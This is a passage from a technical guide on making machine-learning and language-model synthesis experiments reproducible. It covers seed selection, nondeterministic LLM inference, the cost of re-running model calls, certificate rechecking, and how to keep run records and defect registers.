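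Some processes need far more seeds than their average result suggests. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, the agent's notes tend to settle at one extreme or the other. With three seeds, the estimated probability of each extreme has a standard error of up to 0.29. Comparing models is then close to guesswork, and the paper concludes that a comparison needs tens of seeds per model.

### Detecting selective seeds

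An author who runs many seeds and reports only the best ones can make almost any method look better. Henderson and colleagues found papers that averaged only the top few of their runs. For normally distributed results, the best three of ten runs average about 1.07 standard deviations above the true mean. In the drone-hover training of Haridevan and colleagues, returns had a standard deviation of 1.27 between seeds, so reporting only the best three of ten runs would add about 1.4 to an average return of 18.

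Selecting which runs to report distorts safety claims even more. If a training method produces an unsafe controller one time in five, three runs chosen without regard to their results would all be safe about half the time. An author who trains ten controllers could find three safe ones to report more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

The selection may be unintentional. An author may stop adding seeds once the result looks significant, or discard a run that crashed under the conditions the experiment was meant to test. Checking a result at the 5 per cent level after each of three equal batches of seeds raises the chance of a false finding to about 11 per cent. Dropping failed runs also changes what the average measures. *AllocBench* discloses one such exclusion. It leaves a seed out of its main measure if the agent never commits to a tool, because the measure is then undefined, but keeps that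 seed in the other summaries.

A reader can look for several signs.

- The seeds have gaps or look arbitrary, such as 3, 17 and 41, and the paper gives no rule for them. Familiar choices such as 0 to 9 leave less room for selection. If the seeds come from hashed identifiers, the reader can recompute them, although an author could still try several experiment names. A dated commitment to the name before the sweep closes that gap.
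- The number of seeds differs between methods or benchmarks without a reason. Unequal numbers are not proof of selection, since some settings cost more to train. The reader needs to know whether the author fixed the numbers in advance.
- The results vary less between seeds than in other studies of the same method and task.
- Many comparisons appear without any adjustment. *Probe with Participation Trophies* divides its tests into families, one of which contains 150, and applies the Holm correction, which demands stronger evidence from each test as the family grows.

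When the code is available, running new seeds is the strongest check. Suppose a paper reports three training runs and a reader trains ten more with the same configuration. If the author did not select the seeds, the chance that all three published runs beat all ten new ones is 1 in 286. Such a result would not prove selection, because a difference in software or hardware could also cause it, so the reader should first rerun the published seeds. If these still give the published results and the new seeds do not, selection becomes the more likely explanation.

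## Re-running language-model synthesis and what it costs

Seeds fix the cart's starting positions and the planner's candidate plans, but not the program that a language model writes. Even including a seed in the cart experiment's requests to GPT-5.4 would not have guaranteed the same program. Anyone who repeats the experiment must therefore either load the stored programs or pay for new ones.

### Why one request returns different programs

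A language model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every possible token and picks one at random with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, and a seed initialises the random choice. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one, so a model at temperature zero always picks that token. This removes the randomness from the choice, but the scores can still differ from one request to the next.

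A provider's server processes many users' requests in one batch and picks computing routines to suit the batch's size. Different routines can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Language models also tend to run in low-precision number formats. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart. When two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token.

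In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified batching as the main cause of the variation in outputs, because server load, "and thus batch-size", varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users cannot see or control the other requests in the batch, so the variation looks random to them. Many engineers had blamed additions whose order depends on which thread finishes first. A typical pass through a language model contains no such additions, though they are a plausible cause of variation in the GPU physics simulators.

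According to UNC Charlotte's course slides on the study, Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, produced 80 distinct outputs when it answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. With routines that always add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

Longer outputs are more likely to change when the model is re-run. If, for illustration, each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a 500-token program would be unchanged in 61 per cent of re-runs, but a 10,000-token chain of reasoning almost never would be. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) finds the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

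Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, express the dependence as

$$y=F(x,s;\,M,D,T;\,B),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the seed, $M$ the model, $D$ the deployment (server software, hardware and how the work is divided among processors), $T$ a set of fixed routine choices, here not the temperature, and $B$ the state of the batch. Someone who uses a hosted model controls $x$, sometimes $s$, and the name of $M$. The provider controls the rest and can change the deployment without changing the model's name.

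The batch state $B$ includes whether the server still has the start of the prompt cached from an earlier request, so sending the same request twice can change the calculation even on an otherwise idle server. When Xin and colleagues varied only the load on a server running the SGLang engine with its standard settings, the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5 per cent).

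Providers may serve the same open-weight model with different inference software. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares four inference engines on those school mathematics problems with a batch size of 4. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scored 78.62 per cent on two of the engines and 74.07 on a third, a net difference of 60 problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the best and worst engine was only 0.22 points. A paper that names the model but not the engine or provider therefore omits a detail that can change scores by several points, depending on the model.

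Some hosted models do not accept sampling parameters such as temperature. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) used a standard temperature of zero, but Claude Opus 4.8 rejected sampling parameters, so that model ran with the provider's settings.

### What deterministic serving costs

Thinking Machines' remedy slows the server. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that a test took 26 seconds on the standard vLLM engine and 42 seconds with the deterministic routines, about 62 per cent longer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports the same overhead and adds that SGLang's developers later cut it to about 34 per cent.

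As of late 2026, both vLLM and SGLang have a deterministic mode. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard time per output token, in tests with two models on four Nvidia H100 processors. Their own system keeps more of the fast routines and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time, and seeded random sampling also replayed bit for bit under different batches. The guarantee covers one deployment and one engine version, so an upgrade can still change the output.

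Providers have a commercial reason not to offer deterministic generation to everyone. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs determinism forces its whole batch through slower routines, and throughput falls by 56 per cent. *LLM-42* instead generates text at full speed, checks it with a deterministic calculation, and regenerates any part that doesn't match. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed only for requests that need to be reproducible.

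The slowdown hardly matters for a small simulation experiment. A researcher who runs an open-weight model on one machine can turn on the deterministic mode, or send one request at a time with the prompt cache off. A researcher who uses a commercial model should store every program it generates, on the assumption that the output will vary.

### When the model is withdrawn

Providers also retire models. Requests to the old identifier then fail, and nobody outside the company can generate another program with the model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off its Codex models, which many published experiments had used, but then agreed to keep them available to researchers. An identifier without a version or date is riskier, because the provider can point it to a newer model and requests will still succeed.

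After a provider retires a model, researchers can still run the stored programs through the acceptance test and the planner, but they can no longer check a success rate with the same model. If OpenAI withdraws GPT-5.4, for example, nobody can use new draws to test whether it writes the cart's wall rule as often as Aguilar Martín found. An author who expects readers to question a rate should therefore collect enough draws while the model is available. An open-weight model avoids the problem if someone archives the weights together with the inference engine.

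### Fifty replays of one request

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the programs vary. In its method, Pinductor, a language model writes a simulator of an environment whose full state the agent cannot see. In one environment, Block, a gripper moves along a row of block stacks and senses only the stack below it. The main experiments used Qwen 3.6 Plus through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various providers.

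They sent a byte-identical request for a Block simulator 50 times with the same seed. The first three replies contained three different programs. They also compared each program with the true environment on all 423,360 combinations of state and action, because programs with different text can behave the same way. Of the 50 programs, 18 matched the environment on every combination.

The success rate is 36 per cent, and the half-width of its 95 per cent interval is

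$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.36\times0.64}{50}}=0.133,$$

or about 13 percentage points either way. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of calls, so halving it takes four times as many. With 200 calls the half-width is 0.067. If nothing about the service has changed, the original 50 count towards the 200.

When Six and colleagues varied the seed, 14 of 25 programs were exactly right. The 20-point difference from the fixed-seed rate could well be due to chance (two-sided p-value of about 0.1). The replays show that fixing the seed did not make the output repeatable, but they do not show whether this was due to batching or to differences between the providers behind OpenRouter.

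The paper also reports a separate set of single-call runs on Block, in which 44 of 50 programs were exact. Six and colleagues describe the replays as in line with these counts. The two sets do agree on which environments are easy and which are hard, but success rates of 36 per cent in the replays and 88 per cent in the separate set are too far apart to be chance. Something else must differ between the two sets, perhaps the demonstrations in the prompt or a second attempt after faulty code, since these runs averaged 1.6 calls each. Reproducing a success rate therefore requires both the particular request and the procedure used.

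The choice of program strongly affected the agent's return. In the main experiment on Block, 19 of 30 evaluation episodes used an exact simulator, and their average return was 0.257. The other 11 returned zero, and all of them used a simulator with the same error, in which a gripper that moves past the end of the row reappears at the other end instead of stopping. The demonstrations contained no moves into the edge, so they did not determine which behavior was correct. The cart programs did not vary in this way, since every program from a sample without a contact left out the wall.

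### Stored programs and fresh draws

Replaying the stored programs and sampling new ones from the language model test different claims. If a stored program no longer passes its acceptance test on replay, or the planner earns a different return with it, either the published number is wrong or the software has changed. A replay can also expose a mistake in the analysis scripts, but it cannot reveal sampled programs that the author left out.

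Fresh draws test the rate, but they cannot undo a stored example of a failure.

| Work | Calls to a model | A contrary result can refute | It cannot refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay stored programs | None | The published scores and returns of those programs | The success rate on new draws |
| Recheck a stored certificate | None | That the certificate proves the system safe | That the method usually finds one |
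| New draws, same model | Many | The published success rate | That the stored failures occurred |
| New draws, another model | Many | That the result holds for other models | The rate of the original model |

A replay usually takes little compute. The release of *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026), which tests how language models answer questions from conflicting personal records, includes the frozen model outputs. The full reproduction therefore needs no live model calls and takes about two hours on an Apple M1 Pro laptop.

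That study also stores each answer under a hash of the model name and prompts, so a repeated request costs nothing. The cache is useful for replays but would invalidate a test that needs fresh draws. The 50 identical requests for a Block simulator would have produced one call and 49 copies of its answer, so the measured success rate would have been either 0 or 100 per cent. For such a test, the program has to bypass the cache or include the draw number in the hash.

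An experimenter who re-runs the synthesis also has to decide whether to reuse the original samples. Sending the cart's original samples to GPT-5.4 again would measure only how much the model's answers vary. Drawing new samples would also vary the evidence, including whether a sample contains a contact with the wall, and so would test the whole procedure. The published proportions for the cart come from many samples, so new samples are the fairer comparison.

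A new rate may differ noticeably from the old one without contradicting it, since both are uncertain. If someone repeated the 50 Block replays, the 95 per cent margin for the difference would be

$$1.96\sqrt{0.36\times0.64\left(\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}\right)}=0.188.$$

A new rate between about 17 and 55 per cent would be compatible with the original 36 per cent, a margin of about 19 points either way. With 200 new calls, the margin narrows to 15 points. More new calls can never bring it below 13, because the original rate was estimated from only 50 calls.

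Benchmarks often use only one generated answer per task. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) tests language models on writing solvers for 645 problems with partial differential equations, at temperature zero and with one submission per problem in its basic setting. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 47.8 per cent on the main software library and GPT-5.4 passed 46.0, a difference of about 12 problems. One submission per problem doesn't show how much the answers vary between runs. If each problem were equally uncertain, generating every solver again would move the difference by a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points, so the two models' order could easily reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 54.1 per cent, so its lead is more secure.

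### Certificates that a solver can recheck

A language model sometimes writes a safety certificate instead of a simulator. One kind, a barrier certificate, is a function $B$ of the state that separates the system's trajectories from the unsafe states. For a system that moves in steps from $x$ to $f(x)$, the usual conditions are that $B\le0$ at every starting state, $B>0$ at every unsafe state, and $B(f(x))\le B(x)$ everywhere. Along any trajectory, $B$ starts at or below zero and never increases, so the system can never reach an unsafe state.

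Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, had language models search for such functions in 100 systems. One of their systems has two variables and the update

$$x_1' = x_1+0.01(-100x_1-x_2),\qquad x_2' = x_2+0.01(x_1-100x_2).$$

The system starts with $x_1$ between 0.1 and 0.4 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.55. The unsafe region has $x_1$ between 0.45 and 0.5 and $x_2$ between 0.6 and 1. The model's certificate was $B=x_1^2+x_2^2-0.5$, which a reader can check by hand.

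- The largest value of $B$ at a starting state is $0.4^2+0.55^2-0.5=-0.0375$.
- The smallest value in the unsafe region is $0.45^2+0.6^2-0.5=0.0625$.
- The update simplifies to $x_1'=-0.01x_2$ and $x_2'=0.01x_1$, so each step multiplies $x_1^2+x_2^2$ by 0.0001, and $B$ cannot increase.

The certificate is therefore valid regardless of which model wrote it or how many attempts it took, but it covers only this update. If 0.01 is a time step and someone changes it to 0.03, each step multiplies $x_1^2+x_2^2$ by about 4 and the third condition fails. The exact system, including the integrator, needs to be stored with the certificate.

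For harder systems, a satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver can do the checking. This program searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, and the checker asks it for a state that violates one of the conditions. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, describe what each answer settles:

| Solver's answer | Consequence for that condition |
|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | No violating state exists, so the condition holds |
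| Satisfiable | The solver has found a violating state, so the certificate fails |
| Delta-satisfiable | A slightly loosened version has a violating state, which settles nothing |
| Timeout | The solver ran out of time, which settles nothing |

Cao and colleagues allow 30 seconds per condition, so a slower computer may time out more often on the same certificates. A timeout during a recheck is not evidence against the published result. The solver's version also matters, and Taheri and colleagues give the version numbers of all three solvers they used.

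Some certificates need more than a solver to verify. *LLM2Cert* verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems, but SMT solvers alone left 22 of those 81 unresolved. A language model proved the rest in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step. For one *BarrierBench* system that Cao and colleagues extended, a solver timed out on a condition containing a cosine. The model's third Lean proof succeeded by showing that a certain rate of change is always at least 0.3. Finding that proof took model calls, but rechecking it takes none, so an author should store the proofs with the certificates.

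The recheck must also use the original conditions. *BarrierBench* sometimes replaces functions such as the sine with Taylor approximations. A proof about the approximation does not by itself cover the real system, so a certificate that passed the approximate check can fail the exact one. Cao and colleagues restate such problems with the exact functions.

None of this checks how often the method finds a certificate. With Claude Sonnet 4, Taheri and colleagues solved 41 of the 100 systems from a single prompt and 90 with the full method, which retrieves examples, tests candidates and asks for corrections. With ChatGPT-4o, the counts were 17 and 46. Reproducing the 90 per cent success rate requires new calls to the model. It also requires the original database and order of problems, because the method saves each certificate it finds and may show it to the model as an example for a later system.

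### Calculating the cost

Providers charge separately for the tokens they receive and the tokens they generate. For a planned set of synthesis draws, the cost in dollars is roughly

$$C=D\,m\,(1+f)\;\frac{t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}+t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{10^6}.$$

$D$ is the number of draws, $m$ is the average number of calls per draw, including corrections, and $f$ is the share of calls that have to be resent after an error or a cut-off answer. The share $f$ excludes failed requests that the provider does not charge for. Each call uses $t_{\text{in}}$ input tokens and $t_{\text{out}}$ output tokens, at prices $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ per million tokens.

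In the single-call runs on Block, the average call used about 10,600 input and 2,500 output tokens. *ReproBridge* (2026), a study of how well language-model agents reproduce machine-learning papers, gives the prices it used for four models. At those prices, 200 replays of a call that size would cost the following amounts.

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cached input, per million | 200 replays without caching |
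|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | $0.075 | $3.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 | $0.20 | $9.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | $15 | $0.30 | $13.90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | $23.10 |

The same 200 calls would cost a dollar or two with Qwen 3.6 Plus, judging by the cent per run that Six and colleagues paid. The estimates assume every model uses the same number of tokens, which is unlikely because a reasoning model's intermediate steps count as output even when the user never sees them.

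*Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) tested eight models by having each write 30 input scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of molecules. GPT-4.1 generated 2,585 output tokens in total and cost $0.14. GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning effort, generated 369,079 and cost $5.64, of which 98 per cent was for output. This difference could not have been predicted from the length of the finished scripts.

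Caching can lower the estimate, because the provider may charge a tenth of the usual price for the opening text that a request shares with an earlier one. If every replay after the first used the cache, the 200 calls to Claude Sonnet 5 would cost about $5.45 instead of $9.20. In *ReproBridge*, attempts to reproduce the original papers with Claude Sonnet 5 used 4.98 billion tokens and cost $1,726, or $0.35 per million tokens. At the listed prices, more than nine-tenths of those tokens must have come from the cache. Claude Opus 5 used fewer tokens, 3.01 billion, but cost twice as much.

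### Two cost accounts

Aguilar Martín's account for the cart preprint lists 1,959 calls over 625 cells. A cell is normally one combination of benchmark, parameter value, model and seed. The average is 3.1 calls per cell, but two cells account for 640 of the calls, and the other 623 cells average 2.1.

Those two cells cannot be single draws, since a draw in the main runs makes at most six calls, one for the first program and five for corrections. The figure would fit two sets of 20 seeds in which every draw used a first call and 15 corrections, as $2\times20\times16=640$. The preprint includes a treatment with three times the usual budget, so the account probably uses "cell" in two senses. Draws that keep failing cost the most because they use every correction allowed, while successful draws stop early. A budget based on the successful draws would therefore be too low.

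Aguilar Martín did not record token counts, so the account gives only a range of one to ten million tokens and a cost in the single to low double digits of dollars. That range is about 500 to 5,100 tokens per call. The LAMMPS bills imply GPT-5.4 prices of about $2.60 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, ten million tokens would cost $26 if all were input and $57 if a quarter were output. Ten million tokens is therefore consistent with the stated cost only if output was a small share or much of the work ran on the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini. The companion preprint on games gives only a total of about $2 for all its experiments.

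Part of the missing record could still be recovered. The script can regenerate the first prompts, so their tokens can be counted. The stored programs give the length of the final answers, but not of any hidden reasoning. In *AuXSpec* (2026), where language models write formal specifications of programs, hidden reasoning made up 91.9 per cent of the output tokens in the main account. Two of the paper's nine accounts also recorded calls but no tokens, so *AuXSpec* estimated their usage from the exact number of calls and the average usage of comparable calls. For the cart, 20 or 30 new calls to each model would give a much narrower range than a factor of ten.

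*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) has a far better record of its spending. The study tests whether language-model agents still succeed when the software around them drops the older parts of a conversation. Its ledger totals $750.11 and is broken down by campaign, so readers can look up the cost of any part they want to repeat.

The study also shows why a total number of tokens would not have been enough. Dropping old turns reduced the number of tokens to between 0.84 and 0.90 times the original, but raised the cost to between 2.9 and 4.0 times. The provider could no longer reuse the start of the conversation, and the share of input tokens served from the cache fell from 94 to 48 per cent. At a tenth of the price for cached input, the average input token then cost

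$$\frac{0.48\times0.1+0.52}{0.94\times0.1+0.06}=3.7$$

times as much. Lencevicius also used a slower service at half price for one of the models. A ledger therefore needs cached and uncached input, output and the price tier, in addition to the number of calls.

The total cost should also include failed calls. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* reports spending about $108, including failed and replacement calls. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which compares machine-written and human-written disaster reports, sends every call through one program that logs its tokens and cost and blocks further calls when its budget check fails. The program recorded $31.35 in spending. A budget limit matters most for synthesis with corrections, where a few draws that corrections can't fix can use up a third of the calls.

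### Choosing what to repeat

The choice depends on the claim and on whether the provider still offers the model.

1. Start with a full replay of the stored programs, certificates and proofs. It needs no model calls, and for a claim that a failure can occur, or that a given certificate is valid, it is sufficient. If the deterministic stages are too slow to repeat in full, replay every program behind a headline claim and a random selection of the others, chosen with a stated seed.
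2. If the claim is a success or failure rate and the same model is still available, add a sampled re-run. Choose cells at random, generate new evidence for them, bypass the cache and draw new programs with the original prompt and limit on corrections. Fix the number of draws in advance from the precision needed, and report the new rate separately before pooling it with the old one.
3. Start a new campaign if the provider has retired the model, if the prompt or acceptance test has changed, or if the question is about current models. Estimate its cost from a pilot of 20 or 30 calls and set a spending limit. Its results can extend or narrow the original finding, but they cannot show that the original rate was wrong.

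For the cart, a sampled re-run with an error of at most 10 points either way takes 96 draws, or about 200 calls at 2.1 calls per draw. At the upper estimate of 5,100 tokens per call, that is about a million tokens. Even if OpenAI charged all of them at GPT-5.4's output price, the re-run would cost about $15.

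## Recording each run

A stored program is little use for replaying a run without the sample, settings and seeds, which are hard to reconstruct if nobody saved them. Each run saves its inputs, outputs, status and the identity of its software in a file called a run record. The script should write this file automatically, because people are most likely to forget to take notes when a run has gone wrong.

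### Ten fields

| Field | What to store | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Command and configuration | The exact command, and every setting after the program has applied defaults and overrides | What value did an option have if nobody set it? |
| Code | The commit (the version-control system's identifier for a saved state of the code), the modified files and their differences from it | Which code produced this result? |
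| Environment | Python version, lockfile hash or container digest, processor, drivers, thread count | Could new software or hardware explain a different number? |
| Integrator | Method, step, update order, event rule, any solver warnings | Did the solver finish, and does the verdict depend on it? |
| Seeds | The seed of every random stream | Which runs share a sample? |
| Model identity | Name requested, name returned, provider, sampling settings | Did the model change during the sweep? |
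| Prompts and replies | The full text of every call, in order | What did the model have in front of it? |
| Token usage | Input, cached input, output, price tier | What would a repetition cost? |
| Raw outcomes | The result of every episode | Does the conclusion survive a different measure? |
| Duration and exit status | Start and end times, exit code, reason for stopping | Which runs are missing, and why? |

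The full configuration needs to be saved as well as the command, because a command such as `--wall 8` leaves all other settings at defaults that a later version of the code may change. In the ring experiments, Aguilar Martín saves all of the harness's arguments in every result file, so the settings stay with the numbers even if someone moves the file.

A commit identifies the code that ran only if there were no uncommitted changes at the time. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small neural networks to study how a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Their run records contain the commit and a list of any files with uncommitted changes. A reader can tell from the list that the released code may differ from the code that ran. If the records also included the changes themselves, usually a few kilobytes, the reader could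 restore the code that ran. They disclose that for their earliest experiments, which predate this policy, they cite only the repository's initial commit.

Aguilar Martín identifies the model in each run by its deployment name, a label that the user chooses on some hosting services, and made each label match the model version. The record will be wrong if someone points the label at another version, so the model name in the provider's reply is a useful second check.

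In *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026), language-model agents propose physical laws and ordinary code scores them. A model was retired in the middle of one experiment, so seeds 0 to 3 ran on a mixture of Gemini and an NVIDIA-hosted model, and seeds 4 to 7 ran on Gemini alone. In one arm, none of the first four seeds found the law's correction term, but two of the last four did. Shetty and Braga-Neto knew which models had served each seed, so they could report the two groups separately. Without that information, the difference would have looked like ordinary variation between seeds.

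An exit code of 0 means only that the program ended normally, which a simulation can do even after its numbers have overflowed. *EvoSim* (Song, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds physical models of batteries. It compares their predictions with measurements only after checking that the intended equations were active, the simulation ran to completion and its outputs are finite. A run record should store the results of such checks beside the exit code.

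### One cart cell

The record below describes a synthesis draw for the cart with its wall at 8. The settings and seeds follow Aguilar Martín's experiment, but the format, identifiers, times, token counts and outcomes are invented.

```json
{
  "run_id": "cart/wall=8/gpt-5.4-mini/sample=3/attempt=1",
  "status": {"exit_code": 0, "result": "completed", "superseded_by": null},
  "legs": [{"start": "2026-10-05T09:14:02Z", "seconds": 71.4}],
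  "command": "python synth.py --config cart.json --wall 8 --sample 3",
  "config": {"wall": 8.0, "rollouts": 40, "steps": 80, "tolerance": 1e-9,
             "max_corrections": 5, "wall_rule_in_prompt": false},
  "code": {"commit": "9d41c07", "modified": ["planner.py"],
           "diff": "changes.patch"},
  "environment": {"python": "3.13.7", "lockfile_sha256": "5be0...",
                  "cpu": "x86-64", "threads": 1},
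  "integrator": {"method": "semi-implicit Euler", "dt": 0.1,
                 "event": "position = wall, velocity = 0", "finite": true},
  "seeds": {"sample": 40000, "episodes": [900000, 901000, 902000]},
  "model": {"provider": "OpenAI", "requested": "gpt-5.4-mini",
            "returned": "gpt-5.4-mini", "sampling": "provider default"},
  "calls": [{"request_id": "req_71f...", "prompt": "prompt1.txt",
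             "reply": "reply1.txt", "price_tier": "standard",
             "tokens": {"input": 2140, "cached": 0, "output": 655}}],
  "acceptance": {"matched": 3200, "total": 3200, "contacts_in_sample": 0},
  "episodes": [{"return": 0.02, "first_contact": 28},
               {"return": 0.02, "first_contact": 31},
               {"return": 0.03, "first_contact": 29}]
}
```

Because `contacts_in_sample` is zero, the perfect acceptance score is no evidence about the wall. The record also lists `planner.py` as modified, and until someone reads the patch, that change remains a possible cause of the three collisions. The token counts take only one line to record. The cart preprint omitted them, which left its cost uncertain by a factor of ten.

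### Every episode, with its raw value

Individual results matter as much for paired synthesis draws as for the cart's paired episodes. For example, in one variant of the task in Aguilar Martín's follow-up with the ring, the ring has a gap, and the prompt includes an automatic summary of whether the observed contacts form a closed loop. To see whether the summary influences the language model, Aguilar Martín reversed that claim in the prompt and compared the resulting programs with those from the original prompt, using the same 60 seeds.

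The two versions disagreed on 11 seeds. In nine of these the program's shape moved towards the reversed claim, and in two it moved away. An exact test on the 11 disagreements gives

$$p=\frac{2\left[\binom{11}{0}+\binom{11}{1}+\binom{11}{2}\right]}{2^{11}}=0.065,$$

so Aguilar Martín does not claim that the summary caused the change. The two totals alone would have shown only a net shift of seven programs. Seven disagreements in one direction and none in the other would give the same shift with a p-value of 0.016.

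An individual result can also refute a general claim. Aguilar Martín reports seed 50543 as a counterexample to the intuitive claim that if a random rollout gets through a narrow gap in the ring, the same actions would get it through a wider one. Touching the ring stops the moving point, and the stop can put it on a path that later leads inside. An average over thousands of rollouts would hide such a case, but anyone with the seed can replay it.

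Logs should also record the value behind each verdict. Shetty and Braga-Neto preregistered a numerical test with a threshold of $10^{-7}$. It passed on their original platform but failed on a second, where the value was $1.2\times10^{-7}$. The verdicts alone would show only a contradiction, whereas the values show a near miss at the level of the integrator's numerical error. Shetty and Braga-Neto count the prediction as platform-dependent.

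### Writing after each unit

The script should save the results of each cell in a sweep as soon as that cell finishes. A sweep of seven wall positions and 20 seeds has 140 cells. If the script writes its results only at the end, a power cut during the last cell destroys the results of the other 139, along with any language-model replies that can't be regenerated.

1. Before starting, write a plan file that lists all 140 cells.
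2. Save every model reply as it arrives, before testing the program in it.
3. Write the finished record under a temporary name and rename it once it is complete, so that an interruption cannot leave half a record under the final name.
4. On restarting, skip a cell only if its record is complete and its configuration and code match the current ones. Otherwise the sweep may mix results from two versions of the program.
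5. Add the start and end of each leg, meaning each stretch of uninterrupted work, to the record.

An interrupted sweep is simple to resume exactly if the program computes each cell's seed from the cell's description. If all cells draw from one generator, the script has to save and restore the generator's state. For a long training run, it also has to save and restore the network weights and the optimiser's state. To test resumption, an author can stop a small sweep halfway, resume it, and compare the result files with those of an uninterrupted sweep. Recorded times should go in a separate file or field, since they always differ.

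Aguilar Martín saves long runs after each unit and reports that they resume exactly. Borobia and colleagues save one of their campaigns in small chunks so that it can be resumed. However, the 306.1 minutes they recorded for a resumed campaign cover only the time since it last resumed, so their total of 1,147.5 minutes is a lower bound. They mark the incomplete figure in their cost table.

### Failed, retried and superseded runs

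Suppose an experimenter runs 100 episodes, and a collision sometimes makes the simulator crash. Violations occur in 16 episodes, and 12 of these crash before the program writes a result. Another four episodes crash without a violation.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 4 | 80 | 84 |
| Crashed | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| All | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Dropping the crashed episodes gives a violation rate of 4/84, or 4.8 per cent, when the true rate is 16 per cent. In general, if the violation rate is $v$ and the program completes a share $q_v$ of violating episodes and $q_s$ of safe ones, the reported rate is

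$$\frac{v\,q_v}{v\,q_v+(1-v)\,q_s}.$$

The reported rate is correct only if both kinds of episode are equally likely to finish. Replacing crashed episodes with new seeds does not help, because the replacements are also counted only if they finish. More data narrows the confidence interval but leaves the bias in place. With 1,000 completed episodes at this rate, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 3.6 to 6.3 per cent.

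If the records do not show what happened before a crash, the author can still give bounds. Here, at least 4 and at most 20 of the 100 episodes contained a violation, so the author can correctly report a rate of between 4 and 20 per cent, but not the more precise 4.8 per cent.

Some failures, such as a full disk or an outage at the provider, are unrelated to the experiment. Rerunning those cells with the same seeds and inputs is reasonable if the author keeps both records and decided beforehand which causes justify a retry. A timeout or a numerical overflow usually depends on what the controller did, so it should be reported as an outcome.

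Even a justified retry gives a method another chance to pass. Shetty and Braga-Neto had set a threshold of six successes in eight seeds for a test of whether their agents could infer a hidden property in a new simulated world. The first run had four successes, and an outage of about six hours disrupted four of its seeds. Minutes after seeing this result, they registered a second run with the same threshold, and it had six successes. They report both runs and advise readers to treat the second as a retry after a failure.

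The advice is sound. If each of the eight seeds had an even chance of success, the probability of six or more successes in one run would be 37/256, or 14 per cent. Allowing a second run after a failure raises this to 27 per cent. The two runs together had ten successes in 16, a lower proportion than the required six in eight, though the outage makes the first run hard to interpret.

A superseded run is one whose result the author has replaced, for example after finding a bug. Its record should stay where it is, with the reason for the replacement and a link to the new run. Overwriting it would hide how much the correction changed the result.

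Failed attempts can also be useful in later work. EvoSim stores the results of rejected battery models, along with the attempted change and the conditions for each failure. On one voltage-modelling task, a version that learned from these histories reached an error of 22.0 millivolts within three submissions. This was 75 per cent lower than the error of a version given a chronological summary of earlier attempts, which did not catch up in twelve submissions. This result comes from one task, and the system also learned from its successes. A failure record containing only "failed" and a date would have been of little use to either version.

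### A register of defects

A run record describes a single run, but one bug may affect hundreds of runs. A defect register lists the errors found in a project, the results each one invalidated, and what the researchers did about it. Borobia and colleagues release one with their code and explain in an appendix how the defects affected their conclusions.

One entry, which resulted from a missing field, concerned a reported finding that exposing a network to more active features at once during training improved its representation. The measure was the number of simultaneously active features at which a linear readout is first guaranteed to fail for some feature. It appeared to rise by about a third, from 5.62 to 7.65. But the two groups of networks also differed in their number of features, which was four times the network's width in one group and twice in the other. The 7.65 should have been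 compared with a group at 8.04, so the supposed improvement was a small decline.

The two files used to generate the paper's tables did not contain the number of features, so no automatic check of those files could have caught the mistake. An external reviewer found it. Both files now contain the number, and the paper withdraws the claim. Researchers should therefore store the resolved configuration with every derived file as well as with the original run.

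Another defect could make the search for the best decision threshold return a worse value than the default. At the largest network width, this lowered one result by up to five active features. Borobia and colleagues corrected the search. To guard against the bug returning, they also added a test that recreates the faulty version and requires it to fail on a case that the new version passes.

They list nine defects and note that in each case the mistaken reading was more interesting than the alternatives. Researchers are more likely to look for errors in a disappointing result, so mistakes that support a hypothesis go unnoticed for longer. The number of entries is also a poor measure of quality, because a project that nobody checks will have an empty register.

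### What a matching hash shows

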